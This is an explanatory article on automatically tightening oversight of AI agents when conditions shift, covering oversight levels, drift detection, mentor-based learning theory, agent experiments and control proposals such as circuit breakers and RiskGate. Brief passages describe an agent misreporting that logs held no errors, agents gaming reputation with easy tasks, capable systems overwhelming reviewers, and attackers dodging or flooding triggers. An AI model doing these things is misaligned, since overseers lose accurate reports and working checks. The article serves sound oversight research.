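# Should AI oversight tighten automatically when the deployment world changes fast?

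## What does it mean for oversight to tighten automatically?

Oversight tightens automatically when software increases the checks on an AI agent because a measurement suggests that the agent's surroundings have changed. People write the rule beforehand, so nobody has to notice the change and decide how to respond at the time. The idea responds to a common practice among companies and regulators, who check an agent closely at first and then less closely as it builds up a record of good work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes this as graduated autonomy, which an agent earns by showing that it is reliable. But the agent may now be working in new conditions that its record doesn't cover.

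Utah has written such a schedule into an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company running a pilot in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. A second Utah pilot, with Legion, covers psychiatric medication and also sets pass marks for the system. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires a physician agreement rate above 98% on the first 250 requests and above 99% on the next 1,000. In October 2026 the state approved a pilot for first-time acne prescriptions, again with three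 stages of physician review, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Loosening can be slow, and Doctronic's system was still in its first phase about three months after it went live, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

The phases move only from close review to light review. The Office can require modifications if conditions change later, but someone there has to see the need. Oversight also loosens without any agreement. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports on an Anthropic study of people who use its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without asking permission in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rises to above 40% by their 750th session.

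### Agents and oversight levels

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions in other software. In the working definition from *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a high-level goal from a person, splits it into sub-tasks, acts through tools or other agents, observes the results and updates its plan, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. The definition also requires that people check the agent far less often than it acts, which matters a good deal for oversight.

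An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of its reasoning, actions and observations on one task. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, by Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), the trajectory starts with $o_0$, which contains the instruction and the agent's first observation. Each later turn $t$ adds the agent's reasoning $r_t$, its action $a_t$ and the observation $o_t$ that follows. Trajectories get long quickly. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, so anyone auditing the answer had a 7,230-word log to read.

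Suppose a company uses an agent to issue refunds and change customers' accounts. The agent takes 10,000 actions a day. The company's staff can carefully review 200 a day, or 2% of them. This daily limit is the company's reviewer capacity.

The oversight level is how closely the company checks the agent and how much the agent may do alone. A simple scale has five levels, and levels 2 to 4 each keep the checks of the levels below them.

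| Oversight level | How it works | At the refund company |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sampled review afterwards | The agent acts alone, and people read a sample of its finished work. | Staff read 200 of yesterday's 10,000 actions. |
| 2. Automated checks | Software screens each action before it takes effect and holds back any that break a rule. | A program blocks any refund larger than the price of the order. |
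| 3. Human approval of risky actions | A person must approve certain kinds of action. The agent does the rest alone. | Staff approve refunds above $500 and all changes of bank details. |
| 4. Approval of every action | The agent only proposes. Nothing takes effect until a person agrees. | All 10,000 actions wait for a member of staff. |
| 5. Stop | The agent takes no actions. | Staff handle the requests themselves, or the requests wait. |

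Engineers have used graduated scales for a long time. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for equipment that people operate remotely under the sea, and the familiar levels of driving automation follow the same idea. For AI agents, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts systems by the role left to the user. A user who is an "approver" hears from the agent when it reaches a failure or a high-risk state, or when an action needs consent, which is roughly level 3 in the table. An "observer" has activity logs and an emergency off switch, which is close to level 1. (The numbers in that framework rise as the agent gains freedom. In the table they rise as it loses freedom.)

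### How a deployment changes

Novelty is a difference between the present situation and the situations in which the agent was tested or has worked well. It depends on the agent and the task. Singh and colleagues give the example of an agent that always saves its output to the same folder. If an administrator makes that folder read-only, the agent's usual method fails, but an agent that saves its work elsewhere is unaffected.

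The statistical version of the idea is distribution shift, a change in the pattern of what an agent encounters compared with a reference period, a stretch of past data that counts as normal. Suppose the refund company uses the last eight weeks as its reference period. A storm then damages a warehouse, and thousands of customers write in about wet parcels. These complaints are new inputs because the agent has hardly ever seen any like them.

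The right answer can also change while the inputs stay the same, which is called concept drift. If the company shortens its return window from 60 days to 30, a request on day 45 that deserved a yes last week now deserves a no, even if the customer's message is identical. In medicine, *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) points to clinical guidelines, which change while patients go on describing the same symptoms. If $X$ is the input and $Y$ is the right answer, the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) separates a change in $P(X)$, called "virtual" or "data" drift, from a change in $P(Y \mid X)$, called "real" or "concept" drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" more broadly, for any change in the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$. The narrower meaning is the useful one for oversight because a monitor that checks only inputs can't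 detect a change in the rule alone.

Some changes start inside the system. The supplier may replace the language model with a new version, so the good record belongs to a model that no longer runs, even though the customers and rules are the same. A tool may also change. If the payment program switches from taking amounts in cents to taking them in dollars, an agent that still enters cents will issue refunds a hundred times too large. The users can change too, as when the company starts selling to businesses and single orders run to hundreds of items.

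An agent can also cause the change itself. Suppose the refund agent is a little more generous whenever a customer mentions a lawyer. Customers tell each other about this, and within a month a large share of requests mention one. Syed and colleagues give such feedback loops as one reason distribution shift is especially hard for agents. They also list stale memory, where an agent keeps using stored facts that are out of date.

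The speed of a change matters as well as its kind. An incremental change, such as a gradual shift in what people buy, leaves staff time to notice it in their ordinary sampling. But an abrupt change, such as a rule that takes effect at midnight, may do most of its damage before they take the next sample.

### The loop

Oversight that tightens automatically has four parts. The signal is a number that software computes from the agent's work or surroundings. The trigger is the rule for changing the oversight level based on the signal, the response is the new level, and the release rule is the condition for lowering the level again.

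At the refund company, the loop might work like this. Every hour, a program computes the share of requests that concern missing deliveries (signal). If the share exceeds three times its average in the reference period, the system moves from level 1 to level 3 (trigger). Refunds above $500 and all changes to bank details then wait for staff review (response). Once staff have reviewed 300 of these actions in a row and corrected fewer than three, the system returns to level 1 (release rule). People chose all of these numbers before anything went wrong.

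A response can cover one action or everything the agent does. Under Doctronic's agreement with Utah, for example, the system refers a single renewal to a physician when it detects conflicting information or when the case is too complex. Raising the oversight level is broader, because it also changes how the company treats later actions, including ones that look ordinary. Since signals can miss problems, a careful design also sets a minimum audit rate, so that staff check a random share of actions whatever the signals show.

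Three families of signal recur in the proposals.

Drift detection software runs statistical tests on the stream of cases as a whole and raises an alarm when the stream no longer follows the pattern of the reference period.

An anomaly score measures how unusual a single input, action or trajectory is. A $4,000 refund to an account opened an hour ago would score high even on a day when the stream as a whole looks normal.

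Epistemic uncertainty is the part of uncertainty that more information could reduce, because it comes from the agent lacking knowledge it needs to act well. An agent that has not seen the new refund rule has this uncertainty, and reading the rule removes it.

### How good is a signal?

Suppose a detector scores five actions. The two bad ones get 0.9 and 0.4, and the three harmless ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the company flags everything above 0.7, it catches one bad action and flags nothing harmless. The detection rate (the share of bad actions flagged) is 50%, and the false alarm rate (the share of harmless actions flagged) is zero. If the company lowers the threshold to 0.35, it catches both bad actions but also flags one harmless one, so the detection rate rises to 100% and the false alarm rate to 33%.

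AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad action scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. The five actions make six pairs of one bad and one harmless action. The bad action scores higher in every pair except one, where it scores 0.4 and the harmless action scores 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

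Even a fairly good detector can produce mostly false alarms if bad actions are rare. Among 1,000 actions of which 20 are bad, a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5% give 16 correct flags and 49 wrong ones, so about three flags in four waste a reviewer's time. Delay also matters for drift detectors, because an alarm that comes a week late is of little use. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), which tests a monitor on a language model that answers questions, reports both the false alarm rate and the average time to alarm.

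### One bad week

The refund company has run its agent for a year with few complaints, and oversight has come down to level 1. On Monday a large supplier fails, and customers start asking about orders that will never arrive. On Wednesday the company changes its refund rule so that customers of the failed supplier get store credit instead of cash. On Friday engineers replace the tool that edits accounts, and the new tool treats a blank field as an instruction to delete the old entry.

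The company sees new inputs on Monday, concept drift on Wednesday and a changed tool on Friday. Its staff can still review 200 actions a day. If 100 of Friday's 10,000 actions each damage an account because of the changed tool, a random sample of 200 will include about two of them. If the company jumps to level 4 instead, its staff carefully approve 200 actions while 9,800 wait, in a week when customers have more reason than usual to be impatient.

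### The case for and the case against

Those who favour automatic tightening argue that an agent's past record is weak evidence of how it will perform once conditions change. Singh and colleagues took computer tasks that an agent could solve and changed one condition on which the solution relied, while keeping the goal the same. On the largest of their three test sets, average success across seven language models fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. GPT-5.5, the strongest model on the unchanged tasks, fell from 97.0% to 74.5%. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), agents managed a simulated company's money for up to 132 months, and most failures came around months 40 to 60, when outside conditions turned from good to bad. Human supervisors may react too late to such a change, since agents can work at a speed and scale that people cannot follow, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes. Passi and Singh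 also argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users grow complacent. A software rule can tighten oversight within minutes, even if the people supervising the agent have stopped paying attention.

Opponents of automatic tightening reply that the signals measure strangeness, and most strange things are harmless. A sensitive trigger would give staff too many false alarms, yet it might miss a rule change that leaves every input looking normal. The people who do the extra checking may also do it badly. The Singapore report notes that both Perplexity and Anthropic describe approval fatigue, where people who see many requests start to approve them without reading, as a core vulnerability. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that long use of AI systems wears down the skills that oversight needs,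 so a sudden call for close review would reach reviewers who are out of practice. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that oversight can undermine the main reason for deploying an agent, which is that it works alone. A company whose agent stops whenever something unusual happens may switch the trigger off. An attacker who learns what the trigger responds to may try to avoid setting it off, or set it off on purpose until staff stop believing it.

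## Why would an unfamiliar situation call for more oversight?

The theoretical case for checking an agent more closely in unfamiliar situations rests on mistakes that nobody can undo. If the refund agent pays a customer $40 too much, the company can recover the money or absorb the loss, and then fix the agent's instructions. If the agent deletes the only copy of a customer's records, fixing the instructions doesn't bring them back. Most learning theory studies algorithms that try every behaviour and keep what works, which makes sense only if every error can be undone or absorbed. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop that assumption and give the agent a mentor to consult.

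### A model with permanent mistakes

The agent works through $T$ rounds. In round $t$ it receives an input $x_t$, such as a customer's request, and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do with that input. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. "Catastrophe" covers any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product of the payoffs:

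$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

Because the payoffs multiply, small risks build up quickly. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, which is one day's work at the refund company, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000.

Regret is the mentor's chance of surviving the run minus the agent's, so 0 means the agent is as safe as the mentor, and 1 means the agent is certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor was certain to avoid. Plaut and colleagues want both the expected regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor to shrink towards zero as the run gets longer. They want the agent to ask less often because an agent that always asks doesn't save the mentor any work. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in real life people see whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. All its information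 comes from the mentor's answers.

To learn anything about new inputs from old answers, the agent needs some link between them. The link is a condition called local generalization. If $\pi^m(x)$ is the mentor's action for input $x$, there must be some number $L$ such that, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

The left side compares doing what the mentor would do with $x$ to copying what the mentor did with $x'$. The right side is the distance between the two inputs multiplied by $L$. If $L = 2$ and the new case lies 0.03 from a case that the mentor answered, copying the old answer adds at most 0.06 to the risk. So if the mentor's own action would be 99% safe, the copied action is at least 93% safe. At a distance of 0.5, the bound reaches 1 and guarantees nothing. The basic argument for treating unfamiliarity as a warning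 is that past answers do less to limit an agent's risk as it moves away from the cases that produced them.

### When can the agent stop asking?

Local generalization alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm asks its mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer. So in general, an agent either asks constantly or is almost sure to cause a catastrophe, even when its mentor never would.

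The proof divides the range of possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, and an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. In a run of 1,000,000 rounds with $L = 1$ and 10,000 sections, an agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections without a question, so it guesses in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in about 450,000 of them. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent with roughly a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe. Asking 10,000 questions, one in each section, would solve this problem, but the worst case for an agent that asks that many questions has more sections.

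The positive theorem excludes such patchwork mentors because it assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes are tolerable. Either of two limits on the complexity of the class is enough.

One condition uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. For example, the class of policies that approve refunds below some cutoff has a VC dimension of 1. For any single amount, one policy approves the refund and another rejects it, but no policy approves a $50 refund while rejecting a $20 one. When the VC dimension is finite, the theorem also requires "smooth" inputs, meaning that every input is partly random and no narrow group of inputs can become overwhelmingly likely.

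The other condition uses the Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on even the best learner by choosing each input after seeing the learner's earlier answers. If this number is finite, the inputs can be arbitrarily hostile. The cutoff policies don't meet this condition if amounts can take any value, because the opponent can always choose another amount between the highest one known to get a yes and the lowest one known to get a no.

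Under either condition, both the regret and the rate of asking fall to zero as the run gets longer. The algorithm that achieves this is fairly simple:

1. It keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and picks one for each round, usually one that has agreed with the mentor so far.
2. In a random share of rounds it asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have answered differently.
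3. Before it acts, it finds the nearest earlier case in which the mentor gave the answer it is about to give. If that case is too far away, it asks.

The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. In oversight terms, the distance is an anomaly score, the cutoff is a trigger, and the response is human approval of one action. The random questions work much like a minimum audit rate. The cutoff is stricter for longer runs because small risks have more time to build up. If one number describes each input, the cutoff is 0.01 for a run of 1,000 rounds and 0.0001 for a run of 1,000,000.

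### Actions that change what comes next

This model judges the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, so it doesn't penalise an agent for getting into a bad position if it then acts as the mentor would there. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by having the agent and the mentor start from the same place and then act separately. Its "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why help is necessary. One action leads to permanently high reward and another to permanently low reward, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one. With a mentor and local generalization, and under the same learnability conditions, the paper proves that the agent's average shortfall per round and its rate of asking for help both go to zero.

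However, the guarantee is weak when inputs are complicated. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, the number of questions grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Leaving out constant factors, a run of 1,000,000 rounds would need about 32,000 questions when $n = 1$ and about 530,000 when $n = 10$. Language models commonly represent a piece of text with hundreds or thousands of numbers, and at that size, by this formula, the agent would ask in almost every round. The 2025 paper concludes that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. But the agent in the theorem starts with no knowledge, and the paper suggests that a set of earlier examples could reduce the number of questions considerably.

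### Do the assumptions hold?

The agent needs a measure of distance that reflects what matters for safety. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps for any spot over 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat two very different cases as similar. The agent must measure distances perfectly, though it doesn't need to know $L$ or build the right description of each case. The paper compares this requirement to having a perfect novelty detector. Nobody has built one, and real anomaly scores for agents fall well short.

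The theorems also assume that the mentor's policy never changes. They allow the inputs to change, even in response to the agent's own actions, so they cover a flood of requests after a supplier fails but not a new refund rule. When the company switches from cash refunds to store credit, a request on Thursday may be identical to one the mentor answered on Tuesday. The distance between the two requests is zero, so the bound on added risk is also zero, and the agent confidently repeats an answer that is now wrong. Only the random questions could reveal the change, and the theorems don't establish how soon the agent would then correct itself.

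Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, study a learner for whom the right answers can change in every round. They bound the learner's error rate at a given time and, in one variant, the number of answers it must request. These bounds cover ordinary errors, so they don't limit the chance of a catastrophe. But they suggest relying less on an agent's past record, since old answers lose value as the target changes and the agent can't expect ever to stop asking for new ones.

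The agent only becomes as safe as its mentor, so zero regret doesn't make it safe if the mentor is a tired reviewer who approves everything.

### What if nobody can help?

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, replace the mentor with the option to abstain from acting, which always earns 0. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The agent starts with one completely familiar point, where acting is beneficial.

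An agent needs some caution in this setting, because one that acts in the first round whatever it sees can have infinite expected regret if extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough. But caution also fails when every input is far from experience. Suppose that every input in a run of 1,000 rounds lies 1,000 units from the familiar point, with $L = 1$. Acting might earn 1 every time, or it might lose 999 every time. An agent that always abstains never finds out which and may give up 1,000 in total, while an agent that tries acting once may lose 999. Liaw and Plaut prove that no algorithm can guarantee an average loss per round that shrinks to zero in this case.

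The two highest oversight levels are a full stop and human approval of every action. When everything is new at once, stopping the agent prevents harm, but nobody learns how the agent would have done. Human approval can prevent harm too if the reviewers are careful, and each decision adds a case to the record. Widespread novelty therefore favours approval over a full stop wherever people have the time and knowledge to review each action.

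### Do real agents do worse in changed settings?

The theorems concern worst cases, but experiments by Singh and colleagues suggest that current agents built on large language models don't handle new conditions well enough to make the theorems irrelevant. Their software runs a capable model several times on a computer task and lists the assumptions behind the successful runs, such as an installed tool or a file format. It then makes one assumption false, and keeps the new version of the task only if the original solution fails and an adapted one works. The agents get no warning of the change.

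Success fell by an average of 31 points on the largest test set, from 63.6% to 37.6% on the second, and from 56.2% to 39.8% on the third. Past success didn't reliably predict how well an agent would adapt. On the largest set, GPT-5.4-mini fell from 94.5% on the unchanged tasks to 61.9% after the changes, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 89.4% to 74.2%. A company that set oversight by past success would have given more freedom to GPT-5.4-mini, which adapted worse.

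Many failures came after the agent had noticed that something was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 each recognised the change in about 80% of runs, but GPT-5.5 revised its strategy in 77.5% of runs and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1%. Even strong models sometimes stopped too early. In one task, the agent had to count error messages in log files, which the experimenters had stored in a different text encoding so that an ordinary search found nothing. In one run, GPT-5.5 treated the zero counts as suspicious, repeated the search, and then reported that the logs contained no errors. A supervisor who read only the finished report would have had no reason to doubt it.

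When the researchers told the agents exactly what had changed, the agents recovered an average of 71.7% of the success they had lost. At the refund company, telling the agent that the account tool now treats blank fields as deletions might prevent more damage than having people approve its edits one by one.

Training raised success on changed tasks as well, but training on ordinary tasks alone widened the gap between unchanged and changed ones. The researchers used one method to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, on different mixtures of tasks and tested it on the largest set:

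| Training | Success on unchanged tasks | Success on changed tasks | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of the same tasks | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |
| As in the row above, with the model also labelling each step (inspect, diagnose, revise and so on) | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 |

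With this method, ordinary training made the model much better at familiar work but only slightly better at unfamiliar work. A second method, which also used only ordinary tasks, raised success on changed tasks to 26.3% but left a gap of 42.4 points. If oversight depends only on the success rate, such an agent is given more freedom even as the gap between its record and its performance under new conditions grows.

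The study has an important limit as evidence for automatic tightening, because the researchers deliberately kept only changes that broke the original solution. The results show how much harm a relevant change does, but not how many of the changes in a live deployment are relevant.

*Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* offers weaker evidence over a longer period. The agent runs a simulated consumer lender that starts with $15 million and fails if its cash drops below zero. Each month the agent can close the books to get an accurate picture, try to raise money, or do nothing. Across eleven models, only 16% of runs lasted the full 132 months, while two finance professionals both survived. Most failures came when the economy turned, around months 40 to 60, but the downturn may not have caused them. GPT-5.4 did nothing in 99.1% of its months and lasted 43 months on average. Llama-3.3-70B raised no money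 and lasted 38. Agents this passive might have run out of cash at that point in any economy, and there was no comparison run under steady conditions.

The simulation shows how extra oversight can come too late. The professionals built up a large reserve in the first 20 months, and new funding took one to six months to arrive. A trigger that brought in human help in month 40, when conditions visibly changed, would have been too late for a company with little cash left. Tightening oversight when conditions change works best against mistakes the agent hasn't made yet.

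### Is novelty the same as risk?

Many new situations are harmless, and many disasters happen in familiar ones. This is compatible with the inequality behind the theorems, which sets an upper limit on the added risk of an unfamiliar situation. The actual added risk may be anywhere below that limit, including zero.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should be judged by whether it catches wrong predictions, not by whether it flags inputs unlike the training data, because a model can be right about a strange input and wrong about an ordinary one. In their experiments, very good scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs could give a false impression of safety, and ranking monitors by those scores failed to identify the one that caught errors best.

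The refund company shows how both sides can be partly right. If 1,000 of its 10,000 daily actions are unfamiliar, and 3% of those are bad compared with 1% of the familiar ones, then 30 unfamiliar actions and 90 familiar ones are bad. Staff who spent their 200 daily reviews on unfamiliar actions would find about six bad ones, compared with two or three in a random sample, so novelty is a useful guide to where to look. But if they reviewed only unfamiliar actions, they would miss the three-quarters of bad actions that are familiar.

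*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of rejection in classifiers that can decline to answer. A model uses novelty rejection when an input is unlike its training data. It uses ambiguity rejection when the input is familiar but the right answer is unclear, as when a customer returns a worn jacket and says it arrived that way. The refund agent may have seen thousands of such claims and still be wrong about a fifth of them. Both kinds of rejection involve a tradeoff. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that a stricter threshold leads to more rejected cases, so the designer has to balance the rejection rate against the error rate.

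Defenders of novelty signals can reply that novelty should be one input to the decision, alongside the stakes and whether anyone can reverse the action. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) describes an established way to train a classifier to decline to make a prediction, which sets explicit penalties for errors and for declining. By the same reasoning, an AI should send an action to a person when the chance that the action is wrong, multiplied by the damage it would do, exceeds the burden of a review.

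Suppose a review costs $5. An unfamiliar request for a $12 refund, with a 10% chance of error, has an expected loss of $1.20, so it can go through without review. A routine change of bank details, with a 0.5% chance of error and $4,000 at risk, has an expected loss of $20, so it is worth reviewing. If the same change comes in an unfamiliar form that raises the chance of error to 5%, the expected loss is $200 and reviewers should check it first. The expected loss also depends on whether an error can be reversed. If the bank can recover 90% of a wrong payment, the expected loss on the routine change falls to $2, which is less than the cost of the review.

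The model of Liaw and Plaut supports this reply. The loss from acting at distance $d$ from the familiar point is less than $L \times d$, where $L$ limits how fast losses can grow with distance. If $L$ is ten times smaller, an agent with the same tolerance for loss can safely go ten times as far. Their algorithm therefore experiments only where mistakes would be bad but not catastrophic, and abstains everywhere else.

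Even when the signals are combined, a change in the world can alter the stakes without anyone realising. Before the refund company replaced its account tool, leaving a field blank was harmless and staff could correct any edit. In the new tool, a blank field erases data. A rule based on last week's estimate of the damage would treat the edit as low-risk and reversible, and allow it. Estimates of stakes also come from a reference period, so a serious change in the agent's tools is a reason to review them before relying on them.

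## What has been proposed, and what is already in use?

Four recent proposals would tighten the oversight of AI agents automatically. Two are by researchers at Google DeepMind. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes safeguards for a market in which many AI agents hire and pay each other. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) sets out how people and agents should hand tasks to other agents. The other two use formulas. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) allows an action only if a safety score exceeds an estimate of hidden risk. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) gives an AI's recommendations less weight as uncertainty about present conditions grows.

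| Proposal | Signal | Trigger | Response | Release rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues, *Distributional AGI Safety* | Activity across the market, such as how often agents trade and how fast they create new tools | A measure passes a set threshold | Higher fees or rate limits for some agents, up to a pause of all non-essential activity | Full activity resumes once an analysis has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, someone has contained it |
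| Tomašev and colleagues, *Intelligent AI Delegation* | Progress, spending, checks on unfinished work, reputation, anomaly flags | A failed check, a budget overrun, a sudden drop in reputation, or a change in the task or its surroundings | New settings, a different agent, loss of access, a stop, or a call to a person | Access depends on the agent's current trust measures, and cooldown periods limit rapid switching |
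| Marín and Chaudhary | Drift in the agent's actions, unequal treatment of customer groups, suspicious sequences | A single limit is breached, or a combined index is low or falling fast | Block the action, tighten the thresholds, or stop the agent | A person loosens the thresholds, or a slow learning process does |
| Dixon | Uncertainty about present conditions, how fast beliefs are changing, and the expected loss | No fixed threshold, because the policy recalculates at every decision | The AI's recommendation counts for less | Authority returns as the evidence improves |

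The two DeepMind papers set out designs. Marín and Chaudhary wrote working software but report no measurements of how well it performs. Dixon tested a policy in simulated and historical financial markets.

### Breakers and escalation

The circuit breakers in *Distributional AGI Safety* resemble trading halts in financial markets. Software watches for a rapid rise in transactions between agents, for one group taking an unusual share of resources, and for a burst of new tools. The mildest responses slow agents by charging them more per transaction or limiting how often they act. These measures don't need reviewers. If the refund company limited its agent to 2,000 actions a day instead of 10,000, the same 200 daily reviews would cover 10% of the agent's work instead of 2%. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a highly capable system might overwhelm its human checkers with more actions than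 they could verify.

Their design also treats sudden improvement as a warning. If agents' success rate on benchmark tasks jumps, or one agent starts creating others quickly, the system can quarantine the agents involved and cap their resources. An oversight schedule based only on past success would instead relax oversight when the success rate rose.

Measures of activity work better for a market of agents than for a single company's agent. When the refund company's supplier fails, worried customers send more requests, so a breaker that responds to volume would slow the agent when customers most need answers. When the new account tool starts deleting data on Friday, the number of edits stays the same, so the breaker would not respond.

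In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues propose that people can check work at fixed points when the environment is stable, but that agents should call for human help as needed when uncertainty is high. The response to a problem depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the damage. If an agent fails at a reversible task, the system can give the task to another agent, but if the task is irreversible and important, the system must stop the work or call a person.

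They also warn that a system that reacts too readily might pass a task back and forth between two barely qualified agents, or let one failure set off a chain of reassignments. Cooldown periods, fees for frequent reassignment, and reputation scores that change more slowly would discourage this.

This design also includes graduated autonomy, so agents with a weak reputation face spending caps and mandatory checks. If an agent's reputation drops suddenly or an anomaly detector flags its behaviour, the system immediately cancels its access, including any access it has passed on to other agents. But a reputation is based on finished work, so it falls only after something has gone wrong and someone has noticed. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can also build a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks.

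### A score against an estimate of hidden risk

Marín and Chaudhary are concerned with agents that have permission for everything they do and still become unsafe. If $x$ is a proposed action together with the current state of the system, their rule is

$$\text{allow } x \iff S(x) \ge \hat{B}(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{B}(x) = U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x)$$

$S(x)$ is the estimated chance that the action fits the agent's normal behaviour. $\hat{B}(x)$ is an estimated upper limit on the risk that nobody can see by looking at the action alone, and $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin. The estimate of hidden risk adds up three terms:

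- $U$ (uncertainty) rises when the agent's recent mix of actions differs from the mix in the reference period.
- $SB$ (structural bias) rises when the system blocks one group of customers much more often than the rest.
- $RG$ (reality gap) rises when actions that look harmless one at a time form a suspicious sequence.

Suppose $S = 0.90$, the margin $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, and the three terms are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.10. The hidden risk is their sum, 0.17. Adding the margin gives 0.22, which is less than $S$, so the system allows the action. If drift raises $U$ from 0.05 to 0.75, the hidden risk becomes 0.87. Adding the margin now gives 0.92, which is more than $S$, so the system blocks the action.

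Marín and Chaudhary describe the rule as a design principle, and their software, RiskGate, doesn't compute this sum. The terms have different units. Drift is measured in bits, bias is a difference between percentages, and a sequence either matches a pattern or doesn't. RiskGate instead runs separate checks one after another. Any check can block the action, and no later check can reverse a block.

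In RiskGate's main worked case, an attacker has an agent attempt five fraudulent transfers of $4,800 to the same account within 30 minutes. Each is just below the $5,000 limit above which two people must approve a transfer. RiskGate measures drift with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and sounds an alarm at 0.085 bits. The attacker's transfers produce a drift of only about 0.002 bits. The fifth transfer is instead blocked by a rule against sending three or more payments to one account when each is below the approval limit and the total is above it. The third transfer already meets those conditions, but in the worked case the rule blocks only the fifth, after the attacker has moved $19,200.

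The case weakly supports tightening oversight in response to novelty, because the drift signal misses the fraud. The system catches it only because someone had already written a rule for this kind of fraud.

RiskGate also combines its measurements into an index that runs from +1, far from every limit, to −1. Drift has a weight of 0.5, fairness 0.3, and the stability of the system's own threshold learning 0.2. The system tightens if the index falls below 0.3, if the index is forecast to reach zero soon, or if any single limit is breached. The last condition is essential because an average can hide a serious problem. If fairness is as bad as the scale allows while the other two measures are perfect, the index is still 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4, which is above the 0.3 trigger. In a second worked case, a loan-screening agent gradually starts blocking more applicants from a minority group. After 300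 applications, the index is forecast to reach zero after another 1,219, although the fairness limit is only 181 away. Marín and Chaudhary call such forecasts conservative, but this one would warn too late, which is more dangerous here than warning too early.

#### Why the thresholds only tighten

When a trigger fires, a component called Autopilot can tighten the thresholds or stop the agent, but it can never loosen anything. Marín and Chaudhary argue that an attacker who managed to loosen the thresholds could make a drifting agent look healthy. They add that people can reverse an unnecessary block but may never recover stolen money or leaked data.

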